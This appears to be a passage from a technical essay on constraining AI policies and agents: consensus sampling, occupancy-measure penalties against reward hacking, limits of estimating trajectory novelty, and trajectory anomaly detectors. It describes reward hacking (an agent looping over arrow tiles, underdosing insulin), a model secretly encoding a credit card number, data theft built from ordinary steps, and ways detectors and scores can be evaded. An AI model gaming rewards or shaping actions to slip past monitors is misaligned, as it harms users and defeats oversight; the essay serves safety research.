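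*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a more practical relative of the pessimistic imitator. The algorithm draws a complete output from one of several models at random, and is more likely to accept it if the other models also give it a high probability. If it rejects R outputs in a row, it returns no answer. The probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the safest models. The user has to specify how many models are safe, but not which ones.

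In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources secretly encoded a credit card number in its images. Choosing a source at random would return such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and with R set to 4 it always returned an image.

Long texts are harder because even safe models may rarely assign similar probabilities to the same complete output. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap can shrink exponentially with length. If it fell by 1% with each token, only about 0.004% would remain after 1,000 tokens, and the method would almost always decline to answer.

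## Comparing the situations a policy reaches

A limit on total KL divergence counts every departure from the reference policy, including those that make no difference to the outcome. For example, two routes to the same shop count as different even if the driver buys the same groceries. An alternative is to compare which situations two policies reach and how much of their time they spend in each. This unit of comparison lies between the single step and the whole trajectory.

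### The occupancy measure

A state is a description of an agent's situation, detailed enough to determine how likely each result of each action is. For a delivery robot, it might be the robot's position, battery charge and remaining parcels. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of its time that it spends in each state, or in each state taking each action. Because a task may have no fixed end, researchers usually give later steps less weight, using a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

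μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [P₁(s, a) + γP₂(s, a) + γ²P₃(s, a) + …]

Here Pₜ(s, a) is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. If γ is 0.99, the first 100 steps carry 63% of the weight.

For example, suppose an agent looks after a server whose backups are on at the start and stay off once turned off. At each step while the backups are on, the base policy has a 1% chance of turning them off, and a trained policy has a 2% chance. The KL divergence between the two policies' actions at those steps is only 0.004 nats per step, but with γ at 0.99, the discounted share of time without backups rises from 50% to 66%.

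### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use occupancy measures to define reward hacking. In their account, a designer chooses a proxy reward by imagining typical behaviour and picking something measurable that correlates with the real goal. For example, in a traffic simulator where a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers, the goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes.

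They call a reward an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is r, with r above zero, over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Elsewhere, the two rewards can differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the traffic simulator, a self-driving car learns to stop permanently on the on-ramp. Cars on the motorway then move quickly because they don't have to let anyone merge, but the cars stuck behind the stopped car never arrive.

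Earlier definitions were harder to satisfy. One counted a proxy as unhackable only if it was equivalent to the true reward up to scaling, and another limited how far the proxy and true reward could differ in any state. Learned rewards meet the new definition fairly easily. If a reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most 10% of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 0.9.

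### The guarantee

The main theorem limits how much harm optimizing the proxy can do:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Each gain is the change in average reward compared with the base policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is the sum over all states and actions of

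(μ_π − μ_base)² / μ_base

To prove this, we first rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. Subtracting r times the true reward from the proxy then leaves the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, which has variance 1 − r². A policy can raise the average of this part only by changing its occupancy measure, which is how often it visits each state. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the increase is at most √(1 − r²) × √χ². Any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward.

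With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.5 standard deviations. If the same proxy gain required a χ² of 4, this lower bound would be −0.25, so the true reward might have fallen.

The theorem suggests maximizing the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), so a weaker correlation means a stronger penalty. The base policy always scores zero on the right-hand side, so a policy that maximizes it can't be worse than the base policy. Improvement isn't guaranteed, because in some environments every policy has a lower bound of zero or less, even when a better policy exists.

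In practice, nobody can calculate r without the true reward. The theorem also covers only policies that stay within the states and actions the base policy sometimes visits.

### Why a penalty on actions has no such guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can give a similar guarantee. The result covers KL, chi-squared and every other divergence in a broad family, averaged over the steps of the policy's own runs, with any increasing function applied to the average. For each such penalty and each r between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy scores higher than the base policy on the penalized proxy but earns less true reward.

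Their counterexample works like the server backup example. Suppose the true reward is 1 while the backups are on and −1 while they are off, and the proxy, which measures the server's speed, is −1 while they are on and 1 while they are off. The base policy spends a quarter of its time in situations where the two rewards disagree like this. They agree the rest of the time, so their correlation is 0.5.

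Doubling the rate of turning off backups raises the average proxy reward by 0.083 and lowers the true reward by the same amount. The average KL divergence between actions is only 0.0003 nats, so a KL penalty would need a coefficient above 250 to cancel the gain. If γ were 0.999 and both rates were a tenth as high, the coefficient would have to exceed 2,500. The theorem's penalty, λ√χ², is about 0.14 in both cases, which is more than the gain in proxy reward.

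The proof fixes the penalty and then builds an environment with a horizon long enough to make that penalty fail. It doesn't rule out a penalty that gets stronger as the horizon gets longer.

### Insulin and four other tests

One test environment simulates patients with type 1 diabetes. The policy sets the insulin dose, the true reward measures the risk to the patient's health, and the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin. At any given moment, a policy trained on the proxy gives doses close to the base policy's, but slightly smaller on average. Because glucose carries over from one reading to the next, the shortfalls accumulate, and typical glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

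The glucose level therefore acts as a running record of past doses. The purchasing agent that favoured one conglomerate 60% of the time would be detectable in the same way if its state included how many orders each company had received.

The other environments were the traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator, a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes, and a chatbot. In the pandemic simulator, the policy set the level of lockdown and the proxy left out political costs. The robot could stand in a sprinkler that made every tomato look watered. For the chatbot, the proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward.

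Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies with KL and chi-squared penalties on actions and on occupancy measures, trying many coefficients. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five runs for the best version of each penalty.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Best penalty on actions | Best penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
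| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same penalty | Not tested |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The difference is clearest in glucose monitoring, where the occupancy penalty closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. No penalty on actions improved on the base policy at any of the 21 settings tried. Weak action penalties allowed reward hacking, and strong ones left the policy about where it started.

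In traffic the two kinds of penalty hardly differ. Either prevents nearly all the damage, and one version of the occupancy penalty, which compared states without actions, did worse than both penalties on actions. In the pandemic simulator the occupancy penalty was better, but it closed only about a fifth of the gap. (In the tomato grid it even beat training on the true reward, presumably because that training didn't find the best policy.)

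These results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the true reward to pick the best coefficient. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that engineers couldn't do this in practice. The coefficients also match the theory only loosely. In all four environments other than the chatbot, the best chi-squared occupancy penalty had a coefficient one fifth of the proxy's standard deviation. The theorem's recommended coefficient is that small only when the correlation is about 0.98.

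Liu and colleagues train a policy against the worst reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. The resulting objective is close to that of the original method, with a slightly smaller divergence term and a different coefficient. Their policies did better under worst-case rewards, as expected from training on them. They also found that policies trained with the original method still visited some states and actions that the base policy never did, because the network estimating the occupancy ratio had too little training.

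The choice between KL and chi-squared divergence also matters. Suppose a policy spends 1% of its time in a state where the base policy spends a millionth of its time. That state adds 0.09 nats to the KL divergence between the occupancy measures but 100 to the chi-squared divergence. In the tomato grid, the best chi-squared occupancy penalty reached 9.17 and the best KL one 7.07. For the chatbot, the two had similar medians, but one of the five KL runs ended in reward hacking, with a policy that won only 12% of comparisons against the base model. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, found that in several small environments no strength of occupancy penalty would rank the good policy above both the hacking policy and the base policy.

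### The missing factor of the horizon

The chain rule makes the KL divergence of a whole trajectory exactly equal to the sum of its steps' divergences, so it may seem odd that policies with nearly the same actions can end up in such different places. The explanation is that the action penalty in these comparisons is an average, not a sum. If Dₜ is the divergence between the two policies' actions at step t, the average is

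A = (1 − γ) × E_π [D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …]

To see how far apart the occupancy measures can be, we stop each run at a random step, choosing step 1 with probability 1 − γ, step 2 with probability (1 − γ)γ, and so on. The state and action at that step then follow the occupancy measure.

Now compare the two policies' complete records up to that step. By the chain rule, a record that ends at step t has a divergence of D₁ + … + Dₜ on average. D₁ always counts. D₂ counts unless the run stops at step 1, so its weight is γ, and the weight of D₃ is γ². The divergence between the records is therefore E_π [D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …], which is A/(1 − γ). Keeping only the last state and action discards information, which can never increase a KL divergence, so

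KL(μ_π ‖ μ_base) ≤ A / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99, the divergence between the occupancy measures can be up to 100 times the average divergence per step. An average of 0.05 nats per step therefore allows up to 5 nats, enough for a policy to spend all its time in states where the base policy spends 0.7% of its time. For the server backups, the average per step is 0.0013 nats, so the limit is 0.13 nats, and the actual divergence between the occupancy measures is 0.058 nats.

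A penalty on the summed KL divergence is therefore at least as large as a penalty on occupancy KL with the same coefficient, and it would penalize the insulin policy. However, it also penalizes differences that cancel out. Two sequences of doses that keep a patient's glucose at the same levels count as different trajectories but lead to the same states. An occupancy penalty on states does not favor either sequence, so more of the penalty falls on changes that affect the patient.

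The experiments don't show how much this freedom helps. Laidlaw and colleagues note that a penalty on actions can be added to the loss. If they applied it that way, the penalty ignored how each action affects later divergence, as do the loss penalties common in language-model training. A fairer comparison would use a reward that penalizes the summed divergence.

### Chatbots and agents

The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that gives a single response, where the prompt is the only state and the whole response is the only action. Both policies receive the same prompts, so the ratio of their occupancy measures equals the ratio of the probabilities they give to the response.

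Treating each token as an action leads to nearly the same result. The state is then the text so far, which only one sequence of tokens can produce. Keeping only the last state therefore discards nothing, and the limit above becomes an equality. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the occupancy KL equals the discounted sum of the tokens' KL divergences. An average per token is still smaller by a factor of 1 − γ.

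They expect the penalties to diverge once developers train language models over many turns of conversation or with tools. An agent can reach the same arrangement of files through many sequences of commands, and its environment may respond unpredictably.

Whether this happens depends on what counts as the state. In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) replaced the usual KL constraint with one on occupancy measures when training agents for online shopping, simulated science experiments and household tasks. They defined the state as the whole transcript, including the environment's replies. The probabilities of those replies cancel in the occupancy ratio, leaving the product of the ratios for the agent's actions. No two transcripts lead to the same state, so the occupancy KL is again a discounted sum over steps.

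Shi and colleagues mainly changed the weighting. Their method gives early actions more weight because they affect every later state. With γ at 0.9 and ten steps, the last action has 6% of the weight of the first. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained this way earned an average reward of 0.666 on shopping tasks, up from 0.641 with a standard method that lacks this weighting. On familiar kinds of household tasks, its average reward was lower than with the standard method, at 0.433 compared with 0.474. Shi and colleagues measured task success, not reward hacking.

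A more recent experiment shows agents hacking their reward despite a KL penalty on actions. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to act in small text-based grids. In one grid, a boat is meant to complete laps but earns points for crossing arrow tiles. The agents learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The two largest models earned about 22 points on this proxy and about 0 on a hidden score for real progress. Completing laps would earn around 50 on the hidden score.

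Çağatan and Zhao trained with a KL penalty in the loss, using a coefficient of 0.01. They didn't vary the coefficient or try an occupancy penalty, so a stronger KL penalty might have worked. The loop is very easy to see in the cells the boat visits, since it spends nearly all its time in two of them. But the untrained models scored close to the minimum, and if they rarely completed laps, an occupancy penalty would also have discouraged the agents from completing them. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of an occupancy penalty against reward hacking in language-model agents that act over many turns.

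### What occupancy leaves out

An occupancy measure records how often an agent is in each state, averaged over time and over runs. It doesn't record which states occur in the same run, or in what order, unless the states contain that information.

Suppose the state is just the task an agent is working on. An agent that wipes a disk before backing it up loses the data, but it spends as much time on each task as an agent that makes the backup first. Their occupancy measures are therefore the same, apart from a small effect of discounting.

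An occupancy measure can also fail to show combinations of common states. The earlier policy combined a guest account, a paused log and an exported customer list. If the state shows only the current activity, and each of the three happens at its usual point in the task, that policy has the same occupancy measure as the reference.

A purchasing agent could also toss a coin once, then place either all 1,000 orders with the conglomerate or all of them with its rivals. The conglomerate would still get each order half the time, so if the state doesn't include past orders, the occupancy measure would match the reference exactly, but the KL divergence over whole trajectories would be 692 nats.

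This is consistent with the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues, which assumes that policies choose actions from the current state alone and that the true reward depends only on the current state and action. If harm comes from a combination of events, the state must therefore include a record of them. For example, if the state included the disk's contents, backing up an empty disk would immediately look unusual.

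But each detail added to the state makes two trajectories less likely to reach the same state. If the state includes the full transcript, an occupancy penalty becomes a penalty on trajectories, and the policy loses the freedom to reach the same result by different routes. Even a short summary of the past can be too detailed to compare reliably. Tracking 40 yes-or-no facts multiplies the number of possible states by about a trillion, and the reference's recorded runs would include almost none of them.

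## Why the novelty of a whole trajectory is hard to estimate

An engineer can measure how unusual a trajectory is by searching for it among recorded runs of the reference, or by computing its probability under a model of the reference. The set of recorded runs is almost always too small for the search. A model can score any trajectory, but its errors add up. If it overstates the surprisal of every step by 0.01 nats, it overstates the total for a 10,000-step trajectory by 100 nats. By comparison, a decision that the reference makes once in 22,000 runs has a surprisal of about 10 nats.

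### Too few trajectories

Suppose the reference never exports a customer list in 10,000 independent recorded runs. If its true export rate is p, the chance of seeing no exports is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. The engineer can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. For N runs, the limit is about 3/N. Drug-safety specialists apply this "rule of three" to side effects that never appeared in a trial, but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can overstate the rates of unseen side effects.

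A rate of 3 in 10,000 corresponds to a surprisal of 8.1 nats. It would take about 1.5 billion runs in which an event never occurs to show that its surprisal is at least 20 nats.

Real collections are much smaller. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, analysed 143,209 runs of coding agents, but these came from 125 configurations working on hundreds of tasks. In the part covering several programming languages, each configuration attempted each task five times, and five runs without an event rule out only rates above 45%.

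The rule of three also applies to an event named in advance, such as exporting the list. An exact trajectory is much more specific, and nearly every long one is new. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) compared recent human writing with an older collection of 334 billion tokens. Only 5% of two-token sequences were new, compared with 98% of ten-token sequences and 100% of hundred-token sequences.

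For a model trained on the collection, the last two figures were 93% and 99%, so by this measure its output was slightly more natural than human writing. The least novel text came from a beam search that reproduced a 408-token passage from the training data, so a penalty on exact novelty would encourage copying.

Agents' runs also diverge quickly. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four models questions to answer with three simple tools. The models needed only about five steps per question, but ten attempts at the same question produced between 2.3 and 4.2 different action sequences on average. Questions that took more steps tended to produce more different sequences. On coding tasks, the same models averaged between 10.5 and 81.8 steps.

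Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimated the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind as roughly the share of past observations whose kind occurs exactly once. If all 10,000 recorded trajectories are different, the estimate is 100%, so novelty can't distinguish a dangerous run from an honest one.

### Reweighting the reference's runs

Importance sampling uses the reference's runs to estimate how a policy behaves, without waiting for exact repeats. It weights each run by the policy's probability for that run divided by the reference's. The weighted average of any quantity, such as the number of accidents, then estimates its average under the policy. A run's weight is the product of the ratios at its steps, and such products vary enormously when there are many steps.

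The purchasing policy chooses one conglomerate 60% of the time, while the reference chooses evenly. The ratio of their probabilities is therefore 1.2 for each order from the conglomerate and 0.8 for each other order. A typical reference run of 1,000 orders has 500 of each, so its weight is 1.2⁵⁰⁰ × 0.8⁵⁰⁰, or about one billionth. Yet the average weight over all reference runs is exactly 1. Much of that average comes from runs with 600 or more orders from the conglomerate, which occur about once in seven billion runs and have weights of at least 550 million.

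The logarithm of a run's weight is a sum over steps, so its standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of steps. The spread of the weights grows exponentially with that standard deviation. A run one standard deviation above the typical log-weight has about 8 times the typical weight after 100 orders, 600 times after 1,000 and 600 million times after 10,000.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the number of reference runs needed is roughly

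N ≈ exp(KL(π ‖ ρ))

with a margin that depends on how much the log-weight fluctuates. With far fewer runs than this, the average weight will probably be well below 1. The older approach is to collect enough runs to make the variance of the estimate small, which takes about as many as the chi-squared divergence, as *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) explains. That number is never much smaller than exp(KL) and can be far larger. For 1,000 orders, the two rules give:

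| Policy | Total KL | Runs needed, by KL | Runs needed, by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the conglomerate 55% of the time | 5 nats | About 150 | About 21,000 |
| Favours it 60% of the time | 20 nats | About 550 million | About 10¹⁷ |
| Always favours it | 693 nats | About 10³⁰¹ | About 10³⁰¹ |

An engineer who has too few runs may not notice, because the sample variance can look small when the sample contains none of the rare runs with huge weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis caution against using the sample variance to decide when an estimate has settled.

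The number of samples needed grows exponentially because they are drawn from the reference. During training, engineers can instead sample from the policy and average the log-ratio, as the K1 estimate does. For the policy with the 60% preference, single-run estimates average 20 nats with a standard deviation of 6, and the average of 100 runs is accurate to about 0.6 nats. This method requires probabilities from both models, so it can't be used when the reference is a record of human behaviour, which doesn't include them.

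### What samples alone can prove

Better estimation methods can't fully make up for a shortage of data. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that even if we know the policy's probabilities exactly, with only N trajectories sampled from the reference, no method can guarantee, with high confidence and for every possible reference, that the KL divergence is more than ln N.

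The proof uses a slightly altered reference, which has a 1/N chance on each run of behaving like the policy and otherwise behaves like the original. It gives every trajectory at least 1/N of the policy's probability, so the policy's divergence from it is at most ln N. But there is at least a one in four chance that it never copies the policy in N runs. Those runs would look exactly like the original reference's, so a cautious method has to allow that they may have come from the altered one.

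With 10,000 trajectories, ln N is 9.2 nats. Using all 143,209 coding runs would raise it only to 11.9. Certifying that a policy had exceeded a budget of 20 nats would take about 485 million trajectories. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states a similar limit for cases where the policy is also known only from samples.

An auditor can still estimate a novelty of hundreds of nats by making assumptions. If the auditor assumes that human buyers make each order independently, one record of 1,000 orders provides 1,000 examples of the same choice. Scoring a text with a language model also relies on assumptions, because the model applies patterns from many other texts to one it has never seen. Even reasonable assumptions can fail for rare combinations, such as the earlier one of a guest account, a paused log and an exported customer list.

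### Learned discriminators

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell the policy's trajectories from the reference's. If it sees equal numbers of both, the ideal classifier's output for a trajectory x is

D(x) = π(x) / [π(x) + ρ(x)]

where D is the probability that x came from the policy. Rearranging gives the ratio that importance sampling needs:

π(x) / ρ(x) = D(x) / [1 − D(x)]

An output of 0.99 means that the trajectory is 99 times as probable under the policy as under the reference, a log-ratio of 4.6 nats. This ratio can be estimated without knowing either probability separately, so the reference can be a collection of human runs.

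A classifier estimates the log-ratio poorly when it can easily separate the two sets. A log-ratio of 20 nats corresponds to an output of about 0.999999998. Raising the log-ratio to 40 nats would improve the classifier's loss on that trajectory by only two billionths, so training provides almost no information about which value is right.

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call this the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. In their experiments, classifiers usually estimated density ratios well when the KL divergence was below about 20 nats, but often very poorly above that, even when they classified almost perfectly. The threshold isn't sharp. In their simplest example, which compares a very narrow normal distribution with a broad one, the divergence is only about 13 nats, yet the estimate from 10,000 samples was still far off. Increasing the number of samples exponentially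 reduced the error only linearly.

If the samples don't overlap, the best-fitting classifier may be infinitely confident. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) shows this with two normal distributions of equal width, centred at m and −m. The true log-ratio at a point x is 2m times x, but when a gap separates the samples, a steeper slope always fits them better. The final estimate then depends on when training stopped or what limit the engineer set, so policies 30 and 300 nats from the reference could receive similar scores.

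Rhodes and colleagues fill the gap with intermediate datasets, each similar to the next. They train a classifier for each neighbouring pair and multiply the estimated ratios. This gave accurate results above 30 nats in their tests. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) argues that this can cause large errors, because each classifier trains on one neighbouring pair but must then score samples from elsewhere. It proposes training one classifier on all the datasets together. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) reports that its method may also struggle when two distributions share little support.

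For discrete data, the bridge consists of samples that combine parts from both datasets. Splicing agent trajectories this way would probably produce incoherent runs. For example, an agent might search for flights and then edit a spreadsheet it never opened. A classifier could then tell the datasets apart by where the break occurs.

Classifying each step given its prefix avoids the splicing. For the policy that always chooses the conglomerate, the ratio at each order is only 2, well within the range a classifier can estimate, and by the chain rule the 1,000 log-ratios sum to 693 nats. But this again requires a classifier that can identify who owns each supplier, and small errors in the same direction at each step add up to a large error in the total.

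### What counts as the same trajectory

Simplifying the trajectories makes them easier to compare, but the result then depends on the simplification. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, average similarity was 0.87 when comparing only the names of the tools the models called, in order, and 0.69 when comparing what they entered into those tools. Their final messages matched exactly less than 5% of the time.

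More consistent tool sequences were associated with a higher success rate, 90.2% compared with 61.2% for less consistent ones. Consistency in the tools' inputs was not significantly related to success. A safety check should still include the inputs, even though a reliability measure might leave them out, because an agent can use the same email tool to send a report to a colleague or a password to a stranger.

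Describing trajectories in too much detail makes ordinary ones look novel. In Badertdinov and Golubev's collection, the model Opus 4.7 made 92.4% of its edits with a built-in editing tool when it ran in one software framework, but only 37.0% in another. If the reference runs all came from the first framework, ordinary work in the second would look novel.

They avoided this by translating commands into broad actions such as searching, reading and testing. Even so, a profile of eight numbers was enough to identify the right configuration out of 111 for 85.1% of queries, compared with 0.9% for random guessing, though differences in the tasks may have contributed. A classifier that separates a policy from its reference this well may have learned only the policy's usual pattern of actions.

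A language model can also choose the categories. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), the model reads all the recorded conversations, writes a list of activities and gives the same label to replies that differ only in wording. If the list has a single label for approving a refund, a refund of $20 and one of $20,000 are treated as the same activity in every later calculation.

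### Trajectory Guard and TrajAD

Two detectors from early 2026 apply learned scores to short agent runs. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) represented the meaning of each step as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and averaged the embeddings over the trajectory. Three standard outlier detectors applied to these averages did badly because averaging diluted the odd steps.

The final design processes the steps in order. It learns to match each plan to its task ("matching" in the table) and to reconstruct the sequence of steps from a summary of 128 numbers. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies caught, and its maximum is 1.

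| Design | F1 | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged embeddings, isolation forest | 0.53 | Final test |
| Averaged embeddings, one-class support vector machine | 0.55 | Final test |
| Averaged embeddings, variational autoencoder | 0.69 | Final test |
| Reconstruction only | 0.75 | Validation set |
| Matching only | 0.82 | Validation set |
| Matching and reconstruction | 0.92 | Both |

The final test had 1,000 ordinary plans and 836 altered ones, so flagging every plan would have given an F1 of about 0.63, better than two of the averaging methods. The full design caught 86% of anomalies in one outside collection and 92% in another, but neither collection contained normal runs, so these results don't include a false-alarm rate. The design's F1 fell from 0.96 on plans of two to five steps to 0.87 on those of 11 or more, which Advani attributes to the fixed size of the summary.

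GPT-5 created the anomalies by inserting one to three unsuitable steps, such as closing a music app in the middle of a task about finding music. The results therefore mainly show that a detector can find steps that don't belong. They provide little evidence about plans in which every step fits.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, built a larger dataset with 63,484 trajectories, half of them normal, from 13 tasks in areas such as mathematics, coding and web navigation. To make an anomaly, they changed one step of an expert run and had a language model continue from there. The trajectories include the environment's replies. An anomaly could be:

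- a failed task, caused by faulty reasoning or a wrong action
- an inefficient run, with loops or detours that don't affect the outcome
- a run that continues when the task is impossible or already finished.

They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to detect anomalies and identify the first wrong step. Its F1 was 81.8%, up from 70.4% before training. It also located and described the error correctly in 53.8% of cases, up from 5.5%. An untrained model twice the size did no better than the smaller one. When the researchers left simulated physical tasks out of the training data, detection on those tasks barely declined, but accuracy at locating errors was 38.3%, compared with 52.5% when they were included.

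TrajAD detects flawed execution, which is useful, but it doesn't measure novelty because it doesn't define any of its three kinds of anomaly by rarity. People often take detours, so a detour can be an anomaly in this dataset but natural under a human reference. A new but efficient way of stealing data might count as normal.

False alarms would also be a problem in practice. If the reported precision of 82.9% refers to anomalies, the model flags about 17% of normal runs. If only one run in 1,000 were anomalous, more than 99% of its alarms would be false.

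### Predicting the environment

The surprisal of a whole trajectory includes the surprisal of its observations, so a reference model that scores it must also predict search results, error messages and other people's replies. Ordinary variation in the surprisal of one long web page could hide a strange decision that adds 10 nats.

Scoring only the actions avoids this, but the score is then conditional on the observations. *GraphACM* (2026) similarly compares repeated runs by merging equivalent situations and checking whether the agent takes the same actions in them.

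Researchers can instead hold the environment fixed. Yagubyan's simulated tools always gave the same answer to the same request, and Mehta's searched an unchanging set of documents. Mehta notes that if earlier runs could alter a shared database, the runs would no longer be independent. The rule of three would then fail, because 10,000 dependent runs may contain much less information than 10,000 independent ones.

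A fixed environment also limits which actions anyone can test. Recorded web pages exist only for the links that someone followed. Estimates of novelty matter most when a policy takes an action that no reference run has taken, but the recording doesn't include the result of that action, so a simulator has to fabricate one. A live environment, on the other hand, changes over time. After a shop redesigns its website, every new run will differ from the recorded ones, much as Armstrong's burritos differed from the radioactive examples.

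### A rough score for the right thing

Per-step scores avoid these obstacles because a reference model can calculate them exactly, but exactness doesn't help if they measure the wrong thing. A floor on step probability passes the policy with the 60% preference at every order, and it would still do so if we knew each probability was 0.5 to ten decimal places.

Suppose an auditor has only 50 records of human buyers, each with 1,000 orders, and counts how many orders in each record went to the conglomerate. The standard deviation estimated from so few records might be 18 instead of the true 16. The policy's 600 orders would still be more than five standard deviations above the average of 500. Even this rough estimate is enough to detect a difference that the exact step scores don't show, provided the auditor thinks to count orders by owner.

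This argument is much stronger for checking finished runs than for training. A policy trained against a rough score tends to exploit the score's errors, as the summarization policies described earlier did with their reward model. If the score depends only on tool names, for example, training can move the unusual behaviour into the tools' inputs. Keeping the score out of training reduces this pressure, but some of it returns if developers repeatedly discard models that fail the check.

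A rough score is also less necessary during training, because the summed KL divergence covers the whole trajectory and takes little compute to estimate from the policy's own runs. Any errors in the reference model also affect the KL divergence, so a rough comparison with real human runs could still reveal something it misses.

Published detector results don't show how well this would work. TrajAD's loops and detours are made of plausible steps, but its overall score combines them with outright failures. A better test would use runs in which every step passes the floor and only the combination is rare, then compare rough trajectory scores with exact step scores at the same false-alarm rate.

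## Harmless new plans and which penalties forbid them

A detector that flags rare combinations of ordinary steps will also flag many good ideas. A floor on the probability of each step allows both a theft made of common actions and a new proof made of familiar moves, while a penalty on the whole trajectory can block both.

### Familiar steps in new proofs

AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems in 2026, and mathematicians have since examined how unusual the solutions are. One problem, the Jacobian conjecture, concerns maps built from polynomials. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches space. If it is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two nearby points to the same place. The conjecture held that the map never sends two distant points to the same place either. In July 2026, work with the AI model Claude Fable led to a counterexample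 in three dimensions.

Written out as formulas, the counterexample looks like an enormous coincidence. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calculates that 1,299 equations have to hold, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao then rebuilds the example from a much simpler operation, multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic:

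- A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can play the part of the linear polynomial. Three different pairs therefore give the same cubic.
- If the linear and quadratic polynomials have no root in common, a small change can't swap one factor for another. After a suitable rescaling, nearby pairs always give different cubics.
- The construction has too many dimensions, so Tao restricts it to a three-dimensional slice. There are essentially three kinds of slice, and one of them turns out to be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space.

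Tao checks the last point by algebra but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. Even so, it doesn't require an improbable step, because someone who had got this far could try all three kinds of slice and find, surprisingly, that one of them works.

SonOfLilit's forum post *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation* notes that nobody had published the model's reasoning. SonOfLilit asked one copy of Fable to write hints and another to follow them, adding or removing detail until the second copy could find the counterexample. This reconstruction shows that a route made of fairly ordinary steps exists, not that Fable took it. But the improbable part may have been choosing what to try, which the hints supplied.

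The evidence is better for the unit distance problem, because mathematicians could read the model's reasoning. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) simplified the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* and found that most of its ideas were already in the literature.

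Thomas Bloom thinks people missed it because it required an unlikely combination. A good mathematician had to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, expect progress from extending Erdős's construction to other number systems, and know the relevant theory well enough to see that existing results would complete the argument.

Suppose each of these happens one time in 20, independently. Each probability is above a floor of 0.01, but all four happen together only once in 160,000 attempts, so a policy that always took this route would have a KL divergence of 12 nats. A budget of 5 nats would let it take the route in at most 47% of runs. The same budget would allow the earlier combination of a guest account, a paused log and an exported customer list in up to 41% of runs, so it restricts the discovery almost as much as the theft.

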